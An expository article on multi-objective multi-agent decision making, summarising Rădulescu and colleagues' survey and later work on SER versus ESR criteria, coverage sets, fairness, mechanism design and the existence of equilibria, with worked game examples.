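# Multi-objective multi-agent decision making and its relevance to value alignment

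## Rewards with several parts and users with different preferences

In a multi-objective multi-agent system, several decision makers share one environment and every outcome has scores on more than one goal. The decision makers, called agents, may be people or computer programs that act for people. Road traffic is a typical case. Each driver's choice of route affects everyone else's journey, and each journey takes time, burns fuel and carries some risk of an accident. The tools for studying these systems come from game theory, which covers agents whose results depend on one another's choices but usually gives each agent's result as a single number, and from multi-objective optimisation, an older field like game theory, which covers trade-offs between goals, usually for one decision maker.

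In *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019), Roxana Rădulescu, Patrick Mannion, Diederik Roijers and Ann Nowé surveyed research on decisions that involve both several objectives and several agents. They are computer scientists at universities in Belgium, Ireland and the Netherlands. The article appeared online in *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* on 9 December 2019, but the journal volume is dated April 2020, so both years appear in citations.

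The central claim of Rădulescu and her co-authors is that a compromise between objectives should be judged by its utility to the users of the system. Much earlier work took what Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, call the axiomatic approach. In that approach, the solution is the set of all options that can't be improved on one objective without a loss on another, regardless of what the users want. Rădulescu and her co-authors start from the point where the agents act and the users get some utility from the result, and work backwards to what an algorithm should produce. With several agents, the answer depends on who receives which rewards and whose preferences count, and the survey sorts the possibilities into five settings.

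### The model

An objective is one of the separate goals on which an outcome is scored, such as cost or travel time. After an action, an agent receives a reward vector, a list of numbers with one entry per objective. In a one-shot game, this is usually called a payoff vector. A policy is a rule for how an agent chooses actions, possibly with some randomness, and a joint policy covers all the agents. A utility function turns a vector of scores into one number that reflects how a given user trades off the objectives. Rădulescu and colleagues assume little about its shape, only that if one outcome is at least as good as another on every objective, its utility is at least as high. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

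The general model is the multi-objective stochastic game. It consists of

- a set of states S,
- a set of joint actions A, each with one action per agent,
- a transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state,
- reward functions R₁ to Rₙ, one per agent, each of which returns a vector with one number per objective.

The model has at least two agents and two objectives. In every round, all agents act, the environment moves to a new state, and each agent receives its own reward vector. An agent's return ρ is the discounted sum of its reward vectors over a run, ρ = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With a single state and a single round, the model is just a table of payoff vectors.

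The model separates a journey's time and cost, which all the agents can agree on, from how many minutes a euro is worth, which depends on the user. Users may not know this value exactly, may be unable to express it in a way others understand, or may have good reason to hide it, since others could exploit it.

### Why one reward is often not enough

Engineers commonly combine the objectives into one reward number by hand. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a water reservoir. The engineer sets a large penalty for floods, a smaller penalty for dry fields and a reward for electricity, then trains the agent and looks at what it does. The engineer adjusts the numbers and retrains the agent until its behaviour seems acceptable.

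One theoretical defence of the practice is the "reward hypothesis" of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards). It holds that one can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Roijers and colleagues point out that the hypothesis allows for several objectives but implies that one can always convert them into a single reward, by first choosing a utility function and then constructing an equivalent problem whose single rewards add up. They describe three cases in which one of these steps fails or is impractical, and the 2019 survey adopts all three.

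Sometimes nobody knows the utility function yet. For example, a public transport operator may want to keep both travel times and pollution low, and have to buy pollution credits on an open market. The price of a credit determines how much pollution counts relative to delay, and it changes constantly. If computing a new plan every day takes too long, the operator does better to prepare a coverage set, a set of plans that includes a best one for each possible price, and pick from it once the day's price is known.

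In other cases the users can never state their utility function. A new train line may speed up travel but spoil a beautiful view, and the planner may have no idea how many minutes the view is worth. Rădulescu and colleagues give the example of a seriously ill patient who must weigh the chance of a cure against side effects. The problem gets worse when a committee or legislature must decide and its members have different preferences. Roijers and colleagues grant that a price is always available in principle, since the loss of the view, for instance, will show up in local house prices. But they reply that using such prices makes people weigh hypothetical trade-offs, which is much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. For the same reason, decision analysts normally present the alternatives before they ask for preferences.

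A nonlinear utility function can cause problems even when it is fully known. A linear function multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results, and some ordinary preferences cannot be expressed this way. Suppose a mining company can send its equipment to a site with 10 tonnes of one mineral, a site with 10 tonnes of another, or a site with 4 tonnes of each. (The situation comes from Roijers and colleagues; the tonnages are invented.) If the weights sum to 1, the mixed site always scores 4, and the better of the single-mineral sites scores at least 5. No linear function therefore selects the mixed site, though an owner with two kinds of customer might well prefer it.

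Non-linear utility is difficult for standard algorithms because they add up rewards step by step, and the utility of the total reward can differ from the sum of the utilities at each step. In a numerical example from the same article, the utility function penalises the shortfall from a target of 3 on each of two objectives. An agent that receives (0, 3) and then (3, 0) meets both targets in total, so its utility is 0, the best possible. Applying the function to each reward separately gives −1.515 per step, for a sum of −3.03. Including the rewards collected so far in the agent's state solves this problem, but the number of states can then grow beyond what a computer can handle.

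With faster computers, an operator could replan every morning at the new credit price, and a larger state space would matter less. But faster computers would not help a committee that cannot say what the view is worth, so the case of unstated preferences is the most likely of the three to remain a problem as computers improve.

Hayes and colleagues later extended the list to six cases, including users who change their minds over time, and gave a practical example. One team had trained a controller for a wet clutch with a single reward that covered both speed and smoothness, and got acceptable results. A later study tried several utility functions on the same task, and some of the resulting policies were better than the originals. This shows that hand-tuning can stop too early, but one example isn't enough to estimate how often that happens.

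Hayes and colleagues also object that a single combined reward makes an agent's decisions harder to explain and leaves engineers to choose the trade-offs. If a household robot smashes a vase, a single value function shows only that swerving would have lowered the total by, say, 3.451. With separate objectives, the owner could learn that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner could then tell whether the robot misjudged the danger to the dog or gave it too much weight. Similarly, an engineer who sets the weights for managing a reservoir is guessing at a government's preferences. Hayes and colleagues think this puts "decision power where it does not belong: with the engineers".

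### Averaging before or after the utility function

Suppose the utility function is available after all. There are still two ways to use it, because chance plays a part and the same policy can give different returns on different runs. One can average the return vectors over many runs and then apply the utility function, which gives the scalarised expected returns (SER). Or one can apply the utility function to each run and then average the utilities, which gives the expected scalarised returns (ESR). With E for the average:

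SER = u(E[ρ])

ESR = E[u(ρ)]

*On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games with Vectorial Payoffs* (Röpke, Roijers and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between ESR and SER with a commuter who wants fast, comfortable journeys. The utility function is the product of the two scores, u = p₁·p₂, so a zero on either one makes the utility zero. Half the days score (0, 2) and the other half (2, 0). Under ESR, each day's utility is 0, so the average is also 0: ½·(0·2) + ½·(2·0) = 0. Under SER, the scores are averaged first, giving (1, 1), which has a utility of 1·1 = 1.

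The gap can change which option a commuter chooses. An invented alternative route that scores (0.9, 0.9) every day has a utility of 0.81 under both criteria. A commuter who judges day by day will take this route, because 0.81 is higher than 0, while one who judges the average will keep alternating, because 1 is higher than 0.81.

With linear utility the problem disappears. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so for any weights w

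E[w·ρ] = w·E[ρ]

and the two criteria always agree.

When they disagree, the right one depends on what the user actually experiences. Rădulescu and colleagues recommend ESR when a single run is what matters, as with a medical treatment that one patient undergoes once. A good average over many patients is no comfort to the one who gets the bad outcome. They recommend SER when the policy runs many times and the user's utility comes from the average. Commuters can fall on either side. One has a monthly travel budget and needs to be on time at least 75% of the time, which calls for SER; another cannot be late on any day, which calls for ESR. (The 75% rule fits SER only if punctuality is an objective with its own daily score. An average travel time does not reveal how many days were late.)

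Röpke and colleagues give a clearer case for SER, in which an athlete trains in a small shared gym. When the other resident is on the treadmill, a running session gives the athlete (4, 1) in fitness and strength, and a lifting session gives (1, 4). The athlete wants balance, so utility is again the product of the two scores. Either session is worth 4, so under ESR any mixture is also worth 4. An even mixture averages (2.5, 2.5), which under SER is worth 6.25. SER suits this case because the body responds to the whole training programme.

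The athlete's case is also a problem for the reward hypothesis. The expected reward of a mixture of two options never exceeds that of the better option, so no single reward per session can make the mixture strictly best. A defender of the hypothesis could answer that the reward should come at the end of a month of training rather than after each session. That seems fair, and it suggests that choosing between SER and ESR means choosing whether to count a day or a month as one outcome.

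By convention, most work on planning and reinforcement learning with several objectives uses SER, while most work in game theory uses ESR. Anyone who combines the two fields has to choose between them. The choice matters more than it does with a single agent, because a game with non-linear utilities may have no Nash equilibrium under SER.

### The Commuting game

Rădulescu and colleagues open their survey with a small game in which two commuters travel between the same two places, each choosing a taxi or the train. A taxi costs 20 and takes 10 minutes, while a train ticket costs 5 and the journey takes 30 minutes. If both choose the taxi, they share it and pay 10 each. If both take the train, each buys a ticket. The payoff vectors list cost first and time second, with minus signs because less is better.

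| | Y takes the taxi | Y takes the train |
|---|---|---|
| X takes the taxi | X (−10, −10), Y (−10, −10) | X (−20, −10), Y (−5, −30) |
| X takes the train | X (−5, −30), Y (−20, −10) | X (−5, −30), Y (−5, −30) |

The survey gives these payoffs but no weights for the two objectives and no equilibria for this game. The weights and results that follow are added here as an illustration.

Suppose a commuter puts weight w on cost and 1 − w on time. This utility function is linear, so SER and ESR coincide. A shared taxi has utility −10 for any w, a taxi alone has −10 − 10w, and the train has −30 + 25w. If the other commuter takes the taxi, the taxi is better when −10 > −30 + 25w, or w < 0.8. If the other commuter takes the train, the taxi is better when −10 − 10w > −30 + 25w, or w < 4/7 (about 0.57).

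These thresholds correspond to how much a commuter would pay to save a minute. The taxi saves 20 minutes and costs 5 euros more than the train when shared, or 15 euros more when taken alone. So a commuter who would pay more than 75 cents to save a minute always takes the taxi, and one who would pay less than 25 cents always takes the train. Anyone in between wants to do whatever the other commuter does.

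Take two commuters who both have w = 0.7. Applying their utility functions to every payoff vector turns the table into an ordinary game with single numbers, which Röpke and colleagues call the trade-off game. It has two pure equilibria, meaning equilibria without randomisation. In one, both share a taxi and each gets −10. In the other, both take the train and each gets −12.5. Both would rather share the taxi, but neither can get there alone, because a taxi without a companion is worth −17. (There is a further equilibrium in which each takes the taxi with probability 9/14.)

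Now replace them with one commuter at w = 0.5 and another at w = 0.9. The first takes the taxi whatever the other does, and the second always takes the train. The only equilibrium has one in each, with utilities of −15 and −7.5. Two further pairings complete the picture:

| Weights on cost | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | both by taxi, or both by train |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | the first by taxi, the second by train |
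| 0.5 and 0.7 | both by taxi |
| 0.7 and 0.9 | both by train |

Fares, travel times and payoff vectors are the same in every row, and only the users differ. The commuter with weight 0.7 takes a taxi when paired with someone with weight 0.5 and a train when paired with someone at 0.9, even though the first commuter's preferences are the same in both cases. An analyst with the complete payoff table and this commuter's exact utility function would still need the other commuter's utility function to predict the choice.

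## Who is rewarded, whose preferences count, and what a solution is

Two commuters can differ in what they get and in what they want. One may pay 20 euros for a taxi while the other pays 5 for a train, and one may care more about money than the other. Rădulescu and colleagues treat these differences separately, since people can share an outcome and still disagree about it. In their example, a group of friends leaves the choice of a holiday to software agents, one per friend. The friends agree on the objectives: low cost, a short distance from the hotel to the beach, many hours of sun, and many museums within 20 km. They will all get the same holiday and so the same four scores, but someone who sunburns easily and loves museums will value those scores differently from a sunbather.

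### Five settings

The survey sorts problems by reward and by utility. Agents have a team reward if they all receive the same reward vector, and individual rewards if they don't. They have a team utility if they all serve one interest, like the staff of a single company, and individual utilities if each serves its own user. An outsider who wants a good result for the group needs a social welfare function, which ranks outcomes using the members' utilities and possibly the scores themselves.

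That makes six combinations, but Rădulescu and colleagues exclude individual rewards with a team utility as unrealistic. Agents with identical utility functions can still get different utilities if they receive different reward vectors. In the Commuting game, two commuters who both put weight 0.7 on cost get utilities of −17 and −12.5 when the first takes a taxi and the second a train, so they have no single number to maximise as a team. A company that employed both could add the two utilities, but the sum would be a social welfare function.

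In the table, V is the expected return vector, the average of ρ over many runs. When each agent has its own reward, Vᵢ is agent i's expected return vector. W is the social welfare function.

| Reward | Utility | What to maximise (SER) | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Team | u(V) | Coverage set |
| Team | Individual | uᵢ(V), for each agent i | Coverage set with negotiation, or an equilibrium |
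| Team | Social welfare | W(u₁(V), …, uₙ(V), V) | Mechanism design |
| Individual | Individual | uᵢ(Vᵢ), for each agent i | Equilibrium, or coverage sets of best responses |
| Individual | Social welfare | W(u₁(V₁), …, uₙ(Vₙ), V₁, …, Vₙ) | Mechanism design |

Under ESR, u(V) becomes E[u(ρ)], and the other rows change in the same way. The holiday example belongs in the second row if each agent pursues its own friend's interests, and in the third if the agents' designer wants a trip that is fair to everyone.

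### Coverage sets

When agents share both reward and utility, one can replace them all with a single agent that chooses everyone's actions. The solution is then the same as for one decision maker: the best policy if the utility function is known, and a coverage set if it isn't. A set C is a coverage set if, for every utility function u that the users might have,

max u(V) over the policies in C = max u(V) over all policies.

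The problem remains hard even when the agents are merged into one. Ten agents with three actions each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint actions, and coverage sets grow as well. Practical algorithms exploit the fact that an agent's actions often directly affect only a few others.

The size of the set depends on what one knows about the users. If all their utility functions are linear, it is enough to have a convex coverage set, which contains a policy with the highest weighted sum of the objectives for every choice of weights. Linear utility is plausible when each objective is a resource with a market price. If one knows only that users want more of every objective, a Pareto coverage set is necessary. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it, and a Pareto coverage set includes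 every value vector that Pareto-optimal policies achieve.

In an example added here for illustration, the three possible outcomes are (8, 2), (5, 5) and (6, 3). All three are Pareto-optimal because each is better than each of the others on one objective. With weight w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second, their utilities are 2 + 6w, 5 and 3 + 3w. The first is highest when w is above 0.5, and the second when w is below 0.5. The third is never highest. At w = 0.5, for instance, its utility is 4.5, while the other two both have a utility of 5. So the convex coverage set contains only (8, 2) and (5, 5).

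Yet a user who needs at least 3 on the second objective, and beyond that cares only about the first, would choose (6, 3), since (5, 5) gives only 5 on the first. If this user faces the choice many times and cares about the average, they would do better by picking (8, 2) two-thirds of the time and (5, 5) one-third of the time, which averages (7, 3). This is why a convex set often suffices when agents may randomise between policies, even if utility is non-linear. The convex set can be much smaller than the Pareto set, which typically grows much faster with the number of agents.

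Randomising doesn't help friends who go on only one holiday, because they never receive the average. It can also be unacceptable in itself, as in Hayes and colleagues' example of a dam controller that has some chance of draining the whole reservoir, which would be catastrophic for the nearby town.

A Pareto set built from averages can also leave out a policy that the user prefers under ESR. The average of the commuter's alternating fast and comfortable days dominates the steady route, so an algorithm that discards dominated averages would discard the steady route, even though a commuter who judges each day separately prefers it. Rădulescu and colleagues knew of no research on building coverage sets under ESR, and Hayes and colleagues still listed the problem as open in 2021.

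### Negotiating over a shared outcome

Friends with different tastes can still use a coverage set to narrow their options. Because they will all receive the same vector, they all agree that a dominated holiday is no better than the one that dominates it, so they can rule it out before their agents negotiate over the rest. For linear utilities, Rădulescu and colleagues suggest a default compromise, which is to estimate each user's weights, average them, and take the policy that is best for the average weights. Agents can then bargain for a better deal than this default.

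Agents who negotiate can reach outcomes that a search for equilibria would miss. Sometimes a joint policy is better for everyone than any equilibrium, but one agent could gain by abandoning it. Agents can settle on such a policy if a contract, or the need to work together again, keeps them from abandoning it.

The default compromise is easy to manipulate, as the three outcomes above show. Suppose Ann puts a weight of 0.9 on the first objective and Ben puts 0.2. The average is 0.55, so the group chooses (8, 2), which is worth 7.4 to Ann but only 3.2 to Ben. Ben would get 5 from (5, 5). If he claims a weight of 0, the average drops to 0.45 and the group chooses (5, 5).

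When agents have individual rewards, different joint policies may be Pareto-optimal for different agents. In the Commuting game, suppose X takes a taxi and Y takes the train. Sharing the taxi dominates this outcome for X, who would travel just as quickly at half the price, but nothing dominates it for Y, because no outcome is cheaper. In general, a joint policy can be the only Pareto-optimal one for one agent while another agent would do better on every objective under a different joint policy.

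One could try to repair the menu by removing only the outcomes that are worse for everybody, which means combining X's and Y's scores for each outcome into a single list of four numbers. But in the Commuting game this removes none of the four outcomes. The survey treats extending coverage sets to individual rewards as an open question. An agent can still prepare a coverage set of its own best responses to the others, but it needs a separate set for every combination of their behaviours, which is feasible only if they have few plausible behaviours.

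### Lorenz optimality

So far an objective has been something like cost, which every user cares about to some degree. Lorenz optimality is a solution for a special case in which each objective is one person's interest, so that (8, 2) means 8 for the first person and 2 for the second. It also assumes that the agents are partly altruistic, meaning that each counts the others' interests among its own objectives and prefers a more equal division as long as the total is no smaller.

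To compare outcomes, one sorts each outcome's scores from lowest to highest, takes running sums, and checks those sums for Pareto dominance. With two people, the first sum is the worse-off person's score and the second is the total.

| Outcome | Sorted | Running sums |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 2) | (2, 8) | (2, 10) |
| (5, 5) | (5, 5) | (5, 10) |
| (6, 3) | (3, 6) | (3, 9) |

Since (5, 10) dominates both of the other pairs, only (5, 5) is Lorenz-optimal. It beats (8, 2) because moving 3 points from the richer person to the poorer one turns (8, 2) into (5, 5) without changing the total. Rădulescu and colleagues call this move a Robin Hood transfer.

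The test doesn't determine how much total to give up for equality. An outcome of (9, 3) has running sums (3, 12), so neither it nor (5, 5) dominates the other, and the agents would have to negotiate between them. The survey therefore calls this a rather minimal concept of fairness.

*Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2024) makes the strictness adjustable. Its test compares outcomes by their sorted scores, weighted by λ, plus their running sums, weighted by 1 − λ. At λ = 0 this is the Lorenz test, and more outcomes pass as λ rises. In the example above, any λ above 0 readmits (8, 2), and any λ above 0.5 also readmits (6, 3). In transport planning for Xi'an and Amsterdam, the method outperformed common multi-objective methods, particularly with many objectives.

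Sorting only makes sense if one person's 5 is worth as much as another's. Doubling the second person's scores changes the three outcomes to (8, 4), (5, 10) and (6, 6), with running sums (4, 12), (5, 15) and (6, 12). The second and third outcomes are now both Lorenz-optimal. This kind of rescaling does not affect Pareto dominance.

The assumption that each objective represents a different person matters just as much. Applied to the holiday, the test would treat an hour of sun and a nearby museum as interchangeable, and would favour trips that are mediocre in every respect. Hayes and colleagues criticise a related confusion in papers that assign a separate agent to each of a single user's objectives, then let the agents vote or reach an equilibrium. These procedures balance the interests of separate parties, so the user may not like the result.

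### Mechanism design

Ben could get his way by exaggerating. Mechanism design tries to prevent this by adding payments that make a truthful report each agent's best choice. The designer first chooses a social welfare function, which may include things the agents ignore. In traffic, for example, it could cover pollution and the fair distribution of waiting times. If the payments work, everyone reports honestly and the designer can plan as if the agents were fully cooperative.

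The survey's main case is road maintenance, which *Planning under Uncertainty for Coordinating Infrastructural Maintenance* (Scharpff, Spaan and colleagues, 2013) studied with the help of interviews with road and rail authorities and contractors. A road authority wants good roads, little disruption and low costs, but the contractors mainly want profit. Good scheduling can save a lot of money. In 2012 the German authorities closed a stretch of the A40 in Essen completely for three months instead of narrowing it for two years, avoiding an estimated €3.5 million in traffic-jam costs.

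In the model, a contractor's profit is its revenue minus its own costs and charges for poor road quality and congestion. Two contractors who close neighbouring roads at the same time may cause far more congestion than either would alone, so the authority has to coordinate their schedules. To do that, it needs information that only the contractors have about what each schedule would cost them.

The basic solution, a Groves mechanism, pays each agent an amount equal to everyone else's total reward. An agent's own reward plus this payment equals the group's total, so the agent does best by reporting honestly, which helps the planner find the best plan for the group. *Optimal Coordinated Planning Amongst Self-Interested Agents with Private State* (Cavallo, Parkes and Singh, 2012) extends the idea to plans that unfold over time. Because these payments leave the organiser with a large deficit,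 the paper also considers charging agents to recover the money. The charges preserve the incentive to report honestly as long as no agent can influence its own charge.

Scharpff and colleagues use a version in which each contractor pays for the costs it causes the others. In an invented example, two contractors, Alpha and Beta, both want to close a road in summer, but the network can handle only one closure. Moving to autumn would cost Alpha €3,000 and Beta €5,000. The authority moves Alpha, and Beta pays €3,000, the cost of Alpha's move. If Alpha had claimed a cost of €6,000, it would have paid €5,000 to keep a summer slot worth €3,000 to it. If Beta had claimed only €2,000, it would have avoided the payment but lost a slot worth €5,000 to it.

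This approach requires the planner to find an optimal or nearly optimal plan. If the planner sometimes misses the best plan, a contractor may do better by reporting false costs that steer it towards a different one. Scharpff and colleagues therefore used exact methods, which can handle only moderately large problems.

The agents must also be able to state their preferences exactly. This is realistic for a contractor, whose private information is a cost in euros that the firm can be expected to know. With several objectives, the private information is a whole utility function. Rădulescu and colleagues point out that users may find this function very hard or impossible to put into words, so that telling the truth "might be infeasible from the get-go". Payments remove the reason to lie, but they don't help an honest user work out what their utility function is. This is a serious limitation,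 because one of the main reasons for keeping objectives separate is that some users can't state their trade-offs.

The road authority can avoid the difficulty. A truthful mechanism exists for every linear weighting of delays against costs, so the authority can compute a convex coverage set and choose the weights after seeing the options. *Bounded Approximations for Linear Multi-Objective Planning under Uncertainty* (Roijers, Scharpff and colleagues) presents two algorithms for producing such options. The contractors, however, still have to report exact costs.

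Some non-linear preferences are also simple enough to report. The survey cites a mechanism by Grandoni and colleagues for users who want to maximize one objective while getting at least a minimum level of each of the others. Naming a minimum is probably easier than giving an exchange rate between, say, comfort and safety. For harder cases, Rădulescu and colleagues suggest that a mechanism might query users during planning, but they knew of no work that had tried this with individual rewards.

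### Which settings researchers have studied

Rădulescu and colleagues found that team reward with team utility was by far the most common setting in planning and reinforcement learning at the time of their survey, perhaps because it is relatively simple. For team rewards with individual utilities, their review of algorithms for coverage sets and equilibria lists two works, one on flow systems and one on reservoir management. In both, each agent represents a single objective. Hayes and colleagues, who include Rădulescu, later cited the reservoir model as an example of mistaking objectives for agents. The list therefore includes almost no work on groups like the friends on holiday.

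Five years later, Rădulescu (2024) reported in *The World is a Multi-Objective Multi-Agent System* that research on problems with unknown utility functions still mainly considered team rewards, and called individual rewards with unknown utilities an important open challenge.

Two papers from 2025 address individual rewards directly. In *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, Lin, He and colleagues (2025) use the Pareto-Nash equilibrium, a concept already established for one-shot games. It is a joint policy in which no agent can improve one of its objectives by changing its own behaviour without worsening another. They prove that such equilibria always exist in finite games that unfold over several steps, and that a joint policy is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for some choice of positive linear weights. Their algorithm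 can explore the environment before anyone states a preference and then compute an equilibrium for whatever weights the users supply, which is part of what a coverage set provides. But it guarantees equilibria only for linear utilities, and it would miss a deal that benefits everyone but requires a binding contract.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Equilibrium under Utility Heterogeneity*, call the setting with individual utility functions unsolved and propose a learning method for it. The agents train together with information about everyone's preferences, then act separately, each using only its own observations and weights. The method is designed for cases where an agent's situation determines its weights, as when a rail traveller in a hurry cares more about punctuality than price. It outperformed earlier methods in their tests. Li and colleagues also argue that the usual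 equilibrium for games with private information does not apply if agents know only the probability distribution of the others' weights. This is hard to reconcile with standard theory, which was built for that situation. The overall target in their model is the sum of all the agents' weighted rewards, which is a social welfare function in the survey's terms.

Li and colleagues also classify an earlier method, MO-MIX, as having individual rewards and team utility, the combination that the survey rejects. This looks like a difference in labelling. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xia and Herrmann, 2026) describes MO-MIX as an extension of methods that divide the value of a joint policy among cooperating agents, which fits the team-reward setting.

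Other recent work still uses team rewards. *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the survey's team-reward model to climate policy. Two papers from 2026 give agents individual preferences, but only to improve the team's result. In a two-agent example from *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the best shared preference gives a team return of −1.5625. Well-chosen separate preferences raise it to −1.5, the best possible, while swapping those preferences between the agents lowers it to −1.75. Xia and Herrmann likewise let each agent learn which objectives to emphasise, while a single team preference, set from outside, determines what counts as success. These individual preferences don't belong to any user, so the methods offer no way to settle disagreements between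 people.

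## How differing utility functions change or remove equilibria

If people with different preferences each act for themselves and no contract binds them, a solution has to be an equilibrium, meaning a joint policy that nobody wants to deviate from on their own. The Commuting game, in which commuters had linear utility functions, always had an equilibrium, though it shifted from taking taxis to taking trains as their weights changed. With non-linear utility functions, there may be no equilibrium, depending on whether users judge individual outcomes or the average outcome.

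*A Utility-Based Analysis of Equilibria in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2020) proves that every one-shot game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium under ESR if the utility functions are known. Under ESR the players are in effect playing the trade-off game, and John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game with single-number payoffs has at least one equilibrium, possibly with randomisation. The result holds whatever the shape of the utility functions and however much they differ. If the utility functions are linear, an equilibrium also exists under SER, because the two criteria then agree.

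### The (Im)balancing Act game

The same paper gives a counterexample for non-linear utilities under SER. In it, two players each choose left (L), middle (M) or right (R), and both receive the same payoff vector.

| | Player 2: L | Player 2: M | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: L | (4, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Player 1: M | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 3) |
| Player 1: R | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) |

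Player 1's utility function is p₁² + p₂², which is high when the payoff is lopsided. Player 2's is p₁·p₂, which is high when the payoff is balanced.

The game is easier to follow with a little relabelling. Score L as +1, M as 0 and R as −1, and let x be the sum of the two players' scores. The payoff is then always (2 + x, 2 − x), and the utilities are

u₁ = (2 + x)² + (2 − x)² = 8 + 2x²

u₂ = (2 + x)(2 − x) = 4 − x²

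So player 1 wants x as far from 0 as possible, and player 2 wants it at 0.

Under SER only the average of x matters, which is the sum of the players' average scores, each between −1 and +1. Player 2 can always cancel player 1's average score by choosing the opposite one, so the average of x must be 0 in any equilibrium. That gives player 1 a utility of 8, but player 1 can always get at least 10. If player 2's average score is 0 or more, always playing L brings the average of x to at least 1, and if it is negative, always playing R brings the average of x below −1. One of the players can therefore always gain by changing strategy, so no equilibrium exists.

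Under ESR the same conflict has an equilibrium where player 2 plays M and player 1 tosses a coin to choose between L and R. In every round x is +1 or −1, which gives player 1 a utility of 10 and player 2 a utility of 3. Switching to M would give player 1 only 8. Switching to L or R would give player 2 an average of 2, since it would get 0 half the time and 4 the other half. Under SER, tossing a coin doesn't help player 1, because the payoffs average out to (2, 2).

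This result depends on the players having different utility functions. If both had player 1's utility function, both playing L would be an equilibrium under SER, and if both had player 2's, both playing M would be one.

### Which preferences cause the trouble

Röpke and colleagues found a condition that rules the problem out. If every player has a continuous, quasiconcave utility function, an equilibrium exists under SER. A function u is quasiconcave if, for any two vectors v and w and any λ between 0 and 1,

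u(λv + (1 − λ)w) ≥ min{u(v), u(w)}.

In words, a blend of two outcomes is never worse than the worse of the two. Economists treat this taste for balance as a normal property of preferences.

The proof treats every mixed strategy as a single action in a new game with infinitely many actions. For example, "L with probability 0.3, otherwise R" becomes one action, and its payoff is the utility of the average vector it produces. An older theorem guarantees that such a game has an equilibrium without further randomisation if the payoffs are continuous and each player's payoff is quasiconcave in that player's own choice. Averaging the payoff vectors preserves quasiconcavity, so the theorem applies.

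In the (Im)balancing Act, player 2's utility function meets the condition because all the payoffs are non-negative, but player 1's does not. Player 1 values the outcomes (4, 0) and (0, 4) at 16 each but an even blend of them at only 8, and this preference for extremes removes the equilibrium.

Röpke and colleagues also show that strictly convex utilities, which always favour extremes, do not guarantee an equilibrium the way quasiconcave ones do. In their counterexample, both players have the utility function p₁² + p₂² but receive different payoff vectors.

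| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 1 gets (2, 0), 2 gets (1, 0) | 1 gets (1, 0), 2 gets (0, 2) |
| Player 1: B | 1 gets (0, 1), 2 gets (2, 0) | 1 gets (0, 2), 2 gets (0, 1) |

Player 1 wants the choices to match and player 2 wants them to differ. Normally, such a game has an equilibrium in which both players toss coins. If player 2 does so here, player 1 gets an average of (1.5, 0) from A and (0, 1.5) from B, each worth 2.25, but a coin toss between them averages (0.75, 0.75), which is worth 1.125. Player 1 therefore prefers to stick to one choice, and player 2 can exploit that by picking the other. So when rewards are individual, two players with identical utility functions can also have no equilibrium.

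The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as some games with convex utilities have equilibria under SER. Users also commonly insist on a minimum level of one objective. The theorem doesn't cover this preference because the utility function jumps at the threshold and so isn't continuous.

### Players who use different criteria

Even when equilibria exist under both criteria, they can differ. In another example from Röpke and colleagues, two players share both the payoff vector and the utility function, 0.1·p₁ + max(0, p₁)·max(0, p₂). Both playing A gives (1, 0), one A and one B gives (0, 1), and both playing B gives (−10, 0). Under ESR, the only equilibrium is for both to play A, with a utility of 0.1. Under SER, this is not an equilibrium, because if one player always plays A, the other can do better by playing A with probability 11/20. The average payoff is then (0.55, 0.45), which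 gives each player a utility of 0.3025.

Equilibria without randomisation are better behaved. Any pure equilibrium under SER is also one under ESR. The converse holds if all the utility functions are quasiconvex, meaning that a blend is never better than the better of the two outcomes. In that case one can find all the pure equilibria under SER by listing those of the trade-off game. (This relies on each joint action having a fixed payoff. If the payoffs are themselves random, the two criteria can disagree even about pure strategies.)

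A pure equilibrium under SER therefore survives if some of the players switch to ESR. This matters because users of the same system may well use different criteria to judge it. In the shared gym, the athlete cares about the average over a training programme, but the other resident judges each workout separately. The other resident also likes running much more than lifting, with utilities of 17 or 26 for running and 5 or 4 for lifting. In the only equilibrium, the other resident always runs and the athlete alternates evenly between the machines.

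The existence proof also covers such mixtures, because a player who uses ESR has an expected utility that is linear in the player's own probabilities, and linear functions are quasiconcave. So an equilibrium exists as long as every player who judges averages has a continuous, quasiconcave utility function, whatever utility functions the others have. In the (Im)balancing Act, for example, if player 1 judges each round and player 2 judges the average, player 1's coin toss and player 2's M are again an equilibrium, with utilities of 10 and 4. If they swap criteria, the equilibrium disappears again, because player 1 then judges averages and prefers extreme ones.

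### Shared signals

Players who can't settle on an equilibrium on their own may do better with a coordinator. In a correlated equilibrium, a random device privately recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by disobeying as long as the others obey. In the game of Chicken, the standard example, two drivers head towards each other. Each gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. In the equilibrium where the drivers randomise independently, each gets 4⅔ on average. If a device instead tells both to swerve with probability ½, and otherwise picks one at random to drive on while the other swerves, the average rises to 5¼.

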